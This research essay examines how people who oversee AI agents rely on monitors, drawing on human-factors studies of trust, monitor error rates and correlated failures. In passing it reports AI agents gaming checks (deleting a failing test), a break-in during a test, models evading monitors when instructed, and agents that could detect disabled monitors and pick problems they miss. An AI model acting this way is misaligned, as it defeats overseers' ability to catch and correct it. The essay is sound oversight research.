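OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the models were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI checked the monitor against an incident it already understood, and it gives no false alarm rate. An earlier alert also might not have changed the outcome, since an alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and the test continued.

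### The missing error rates

An overseer needs to know how much misbehaviour a monitor misses in ordinary use to decide how far to rely on it when it raises no alarm. Neither OpenAI's safety overview nor its incident report gives that figure, or the share of harmless work that its monitors flag. Developers can stage misbehaviour and count how often a monitor catches it, but real misbehaviour may look different.

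Comparing what two monitors catch in use can badly underestimate how many cases both miss. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times and each monitor catches 60 cases. If their errors are independent, both will catch about 36 of the same cases. An engineer who knows only these counts can estimate the total as 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, a method ecologists use to count wild animals. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, as among the three leading judges, both monitors will catch about 49 of the same cases and the method will give a total of only 73. The monitors have caught 71 cases between them, so the engineer will conclude that about two escaped, when the true number is 29.

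Updating the watched model can change the error rates of several monitors at once. The new version's reasoning may be less informative, as Astra's was, and a probe built for the old version's activations may not detect the same pattern in the new one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that developers must measure the monitors' independence again whenever they update a model. Until they do, an overseer has only the monitors' record with the previous version, and there is no published figure for how much of that record still applies.

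## Do the findings about operators hold for people who oversee AI systems?

No published experiment seems to have taken one AI monitor away from people and measured how they used another, so the evidence is indirect. In some experiments people have two advisers and lose neither, and in others an AI system makes a mistake but people have no backup.

### A second opinion beside an AI's advice

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports the experiments that come closest to testing a backup. Online workers decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They saw an AI model's answer beside each review, and the model was right about 15 of the 20. Some participants also saw a second opinion from someone who had judged the same reviews earlier. These opinions matched the AI's answers on 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

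In the first experiment, with 428 participants, a second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The table shows the chance that a typical participant followed the AI, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| Second opinion | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
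|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 79% |
| Agrees with the AI (from the 77% group) | 83% | 71% |
| Disagrees with the AI (from the 77% group) | 67% | 55% |
| Agrees with the AI (from the 30% group) | 83% | 66% |
| Disagrees with the AI (from the 30% group) | 73% | 49% |

Without a second opinion, participants could barely tell the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. Given how often they followed its correct and incorrect answers, they would be right about 71% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made them doubt it whether it was right or wrong. They never followed the AI more when the second opinion agreed, though agreement should have made the AI more believable.

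Poor second opinions also swayed people about as much as better ones. The AI got 5 of the 20 reviews wrong, so someone who agreed with it on only 6 could be right on at most 11, those 6 plus the 5 it got wrong. The second opinions in the 30% group were therefore right no more than 55% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Participants can be partly excused because they had to judge the quality of the opinions for themselves.

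In the second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another AI model. This label made no clear difference to how people used the opinion. But the opinions still came from the same human workers, so the experiment tested how people respond to the label, not how they would cope with two AI systems that share mistakes.

In the third, 336 participants worked with or without a button that revealed a second opinion. People who used the button at least once followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. These people may already have been more careful. An overseer would also have no particular reason to press the button if the primary monitor failed without any sign.

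The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, which is less than nine seconds for each review of nearly 300 words, so few can have read the reviews properly. The experiment is therefore a poor test of careful judgement, but it reproduces reasonably well the situation of a reviewer with far too many records to read. Researchers could turn it into a direct test of a backup just by removing the AI's answers halfway through and leaving the second opinions.

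### Trust after an AI makes a mistake

Most experiments on how trust changes from one event to the next have used students or online volunteers. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 licensed pharmacists on a task close to their real work. The pharmacists used an AI to help check photographs of pills against prescriptions, in two blocks of 100 checks. The AI was normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose harder images to lower this to about 79%. After each check, the pharmacists learned whether the AI had been right and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100.

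A wrong answer changed trust by 15.8 points on average and a right answer by 3.0, a ratio of about five to one. By the earlier calculation, a ratio of a little under four to one would suit an aid this accurate, so the observed ratio was close to reasonable. But the changes were very large, since after 50 checks one more mistake should lower the estimated success rate by only about 1.5 points.

Each further mistake moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so the twentieth moved it roughly eight points less than the first. Experts doing a realistic task thus reacted much as students had reacted to pictures. The pattern probably also holds for people who oversee AI systems, as long as they find out about the mistakes.

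The findings about operators often don't hold for people who oversee AI systems. A reviewer who investigates only the cases a monitor flags will discover its false alarms but not its misses, and so can learn how readily to act on its alarms but has almost no evidence about whether to rely on it when it raises none. Operators have this problem too, but they can discover a miss sooner, because an aircraft in the wrong mode soon leaves its intended path. If an AI agent deletes a failing test, the fault in the program may not show for months.

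The timing of a mistake also matters. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people a series of 14 images that a classifier had sorted, with one false alarm or none. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a serious false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor one did. The differences were clear when participants played military operators but not when they played social media moderators. The experiment did not test repeated errors. But when a primary monitor fails badly enough for someone to replace it, the failure is the last thing the overseer saw it do, so a trust rating taken at that moment will probably be lower than one taken a week later.

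People may trust a system more after it fails if it is called an "AI" rather than "algorithmic". In an experiment reported in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023), 286 people forecast students' grades with a system that was nearly perfect for five rounds and badly wrong in the sixth. Afterwards, trust averaged 67 out of 100 among people who had read that the system was an "AI" and 57 among those who had read that it was "algorithmic", although both groups saw identical forecasts. In a second experiment, with 657 people and financial forecasts, the gap was smaller, at 67 to 63. The label came with a description of the system as either self-learning or rule-based, so the word alone may not have caused the difference.

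Participants thought the "algorithmic" system was more likely than the "AI" system to repeat its mistake. That view is too generous to many AI monitors. A language model in use generally doesn't learn from a mistake until its developer updates it, so a weakness an overseer notices on Monday is probably still there on Tuesday.

### Missed failures

Operators miss failures because they stop looking, or because they look without taking in what they see. Both are problems of human attention, which doesn't change with the equipment. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, still starts from Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst.

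Some users of AI agents interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) also checked only whether the final result worked when they approved an agent's actions or repeatedly told it to fix a problem. One said that you don't care what commands the AI gives "as long as the end goal is achieved". Someone who supervises this way would approve of the deleted test, because the program no longer fails it.

Light supervision isn't always careless. The users checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. It may be reasonable for an engineer not to read every command an agent runs while working on a throwaway script. The interviews show that people supervise this way and why, but not how often serious mistakes get through as a result.

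One large difference is that the operators in the experiments nearly always had the correct information on display, while people who oversee AI systems may not. The MIT pilots could see their descent rate, and the Berlin students could click on the nitrogen flow. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues argue that judging a system well requires both that relevant cues are available and that the person detects them and uses them properly. The pilots failed to meet the second condition. Someone reading a fluent but false account of what an agent did may fail to meet the first, because nothing in the text reveals the error. Telling that person to be more vigilant would help less than telling a pilot.

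The volume of work also affects how easily people notice that a monitor has failed. Imagine a company whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and misbehave seriously in 10 of them. Its monitor catches 6 of the 10 and also flags 1% of the harmless tasks, so it raises about 106 alarms a day. If the monitor stopped altogether, the alarms would stop too, and anyone would notice. A pilot would not notice a failed carburettor warning this way, because the warning is off nearly all the time even when it works.

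A partial failure would be harder to notice. If the monitor caught only 3 of the 10, the daily count would fall from about 106 to 103, but the count varies by about 10 from day to day by chance alone. Reading unflagged tasks by hand would rarely help, because a reviewer who read 40 a day, chosen at random, would come across one of the seven missed cases on fewer than 3% of days.

The tendency to miss failures very likely carries over to people who oversee AI systems. They may be better at noticing that an AI monitor has stopped working than pilots are at noticing a silent alarm. But they will probably be worse at noticing that a monitor is gradually missing more, which seems the more likely failure after a change to the model it monitors.

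Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. The article doesn't specify what they should use if their usual way of watching the system fails. The closest it comes to a backup is a rule that, for some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but as a way to keep the AI system itself working.

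### Distrust that spreads from one AI to another

In the gauge experiments, one faulty aid made people doubt the others. Of all the findings, this one has the best evidence of also holding for AI, although most of that evidence is what people say about systems they have only read about.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In a typical study, participants read a news story in which either an algorithm or a government employee had miscalculated people's benefits. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another employee, in a different state was to make the same kind of mistake, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

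| Participants | Decision in the story | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 300 people representative of the US | Social security | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 202 people in technology | Benefit fraud | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefits | 5.44 | 4.77 |

Everyone in these four studies read about a failure, so part of the gap could reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes. Two results count against this explanation. In the last study, everyone first read the same figure for how often such calculations are wrong. In a further study, the gap disappeared when participants read that the systems doing this work differed widely from one another. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people see algorithms as all much alike, and so take one algorithm's failure as evidence about the others.

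The technology workers showed about the same gap as everyone else, and so did participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms. This matters because the people who oversee AI systems are often engineers, and one might expect their technical knowledge to reduce the gap.

Later work extended and qualified the finding. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had people read about an office assistant, either human or AI, that deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind. In their first experiment, with about 720 people, the story lowered opinions of other chatbot assistants and of other human assistants to a similar degree. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the misconduct lowered opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general. Naming the AI therefore wasn't enough to stop people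 from thinking worse of other AIs, although separate names and voices had seemed to help in the experiment with household lights. Both of the 2024 experiments measured moral judgements, and someone who thinks an AI would break the law might still believe its alarm.

There is less evidence about use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" experiment in which people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use the other, unrelated algorithms.

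Distrust may spread less easily between a person and an AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), which had 219 participants, an expert's mistakes lowered trust in the expert but made no significant difference to trust in the AI that had supported the expert's work. The researchers did not test whether the two effects differed. If people do judge a person and an AI separately, a human reviewer might lose less trust than a second AI would after an AI monitor fails. The experiment did not test this case, because the person failed rather than the AI.

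Whether people are wrong to doubt a backup monitor after the primary fails depends on whether the two are likely to share the same fault. Longoni and colleagues point out that government algorithms come from many different suppliers and are probably not much alike. But language models share many errors, even when they come from different companies. If one model has overlooked a misleading explanation, an overseer has good reason to doubt another model that reads the same text. If the first has stopped because its server is down, that is no reason to doubt a second that runs elsewhere. Participants in these studies never had to distinguish between these two kinds of failure. The drone experiment suggests that many would not, since people in it doubted drones they knew to be perfect.

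When one AI monitor fails, people probably lose trust in the others at least as readily as they do with gauges. Their distrust will be mistaken less often than in the gauge experiments, where the other aids were perfect, because a second language model also makes mistakes.

### Giving each source the right weight

People combine imperfect sources badly in much the same way whether the source is an alarm or an AI. Participants gave too little weight to a very accurate aid in the experiments with coloured dots, and too much to opinions that were hardly better than guesses in the film review experiments. Both errors would occur if people adjust too little for differences in the quality of sources. This finding requires the least extrapolation to AI oversight, because the film review experiments used a real AI model and a second source.

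The main argument against applying the findings to people who oversee AI systems is that the AI in those experiments was weak, and the participants were rushing and had little to lose. A security engineer choosing between two monitors would take more care and might have test results for both. But test results for an AI monitor can go out of date much faster than those for a pressure alarm. An alarm wears out over years, while a developer can change the monitor, or the model it watches, in an afternoon.

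People have trouble keeping up when a system's reliability changes. Those who worked with an aid that started badly and improved were slow to use it more, even over many trials. The pharmacists' trust changed less with each further mistake. That is sensible while a system stays the same, because a long record should outweigh one new event, but it is wrong after an update. The overseer with the most experience of the old version may be the slowest to notice that the new one is worse.

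After an update, staff can learn more about a backup from a few deliberate tests than from its long record. Suppose a backup caught 90% of problems before an update, and there is a 10% chance that the update has cut this to 50%. The old record can't show whether it has. If staff now stage ten problems and the backup catches nine, the chance that the update damaged it falls from 10% to about 0.3%. If it catches only five, the chance rises to about 95%. The tests work only if the staged problems are about as hard to spot as real ones.

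Another remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance, although people liked and trusted such designs less. An overseer could compare two monitors the same way, by reading the backup's output and writing down a conclusion before looking at the primary's. This takes time for every case, so it suits a few important decisions rather than a queue of thousands.

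Misweighting therefore seems almost certain to carry over, and updates are likely to make it worse.

### Training with failures

The case for failure training is strong for operators, since it worked far better than a warning in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. No similar experiment seems to exist for people who oversee AI monitors. The closest evidence is an anecdote in *Looks Fine to Me* about a user whose AI cited an article that didn't exist. The user said this "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. This is consistent with a first failure teaching people who use AI the same lesson it taught the students.

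But the students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. Language models fail in many more ways than a life-support simulator, and an update can remove the failures people practised with and introduce others. A user who has learned to look for invented articles may not check whether a real article says what the AI claims it does.

The training also worked by making people check more. The trained students checked about a third more often than the others, but a similar increase would help little at the company with 10,000 tasks a day. A reviewer there who read 40 unflagged tasks instead of 30 would raise the daily chance of finding one of the monitor's four usual misses from 1.2% to 1.6%. It would make more sense to teach that reviewer to plant known problems among the tasks and count how many the monitor catches.

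Failure training will probably help someone who supervises one agent at a time and can look at what it does, much as it helped the students. The trainer would have to include several kinds of failure and repeat the exercise after major updates. There is little reason to expect the same benefit for people who oversee thousands of agents.

### When the watched system can respond

The pressure in a vessel doesn't depend on whether its gauge works, but an AI agent may be able to detect that a monitor is off, or work out what a monitor looks for, and act differently as a result. In OpenAI's tests, a model evaded monitors when told to. This shows that evasion is possible in principle, but not that models often do it without being told to. None of the experiments on operators included a system that could change its behavior in response to how it was monitored.

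If an agent can respond to the loss of the primary monitor, that loss is itself evidence of trouble, as it would be with a gauge that breaks more often when the pressure is high. Suppose the chance that an agent is misbehaving is normally 1%, but 5% when the agent can tell that the primary is off. Silence from a backup with a likelihood ratio of 0.4 would leave a 0.4% chance of trouble in the first case and 2.1% in the second. The backup is equally good in both cases, but the remaining risk is about five times as high in the second. Someone used to instruments might well miss this, because the backup gives no sign that the risk has changed.

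Staged tests also lose some of their value. They show how well the monitor catches problems that staff have thought of, written as staff would write them. An agent trying to avoid the monitor would choose the kinds of problems it is least likely to catch. An overseer could therefore approve a monitor that caught nine out of ten staged problems and still overestimate how well it would catch such an agent.

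People have experience with things that act differently when watched, mostly other people. Auditors arrive unannounced, and shops don't reveal which cameras are working. Overseers would plausibly be as cautious with AI agents if they thought the agents could evade checks, but the research on operators can't show whether they would. That research is a better guide to how overseers will treat a backup when the agent can't tell which monitors are running.
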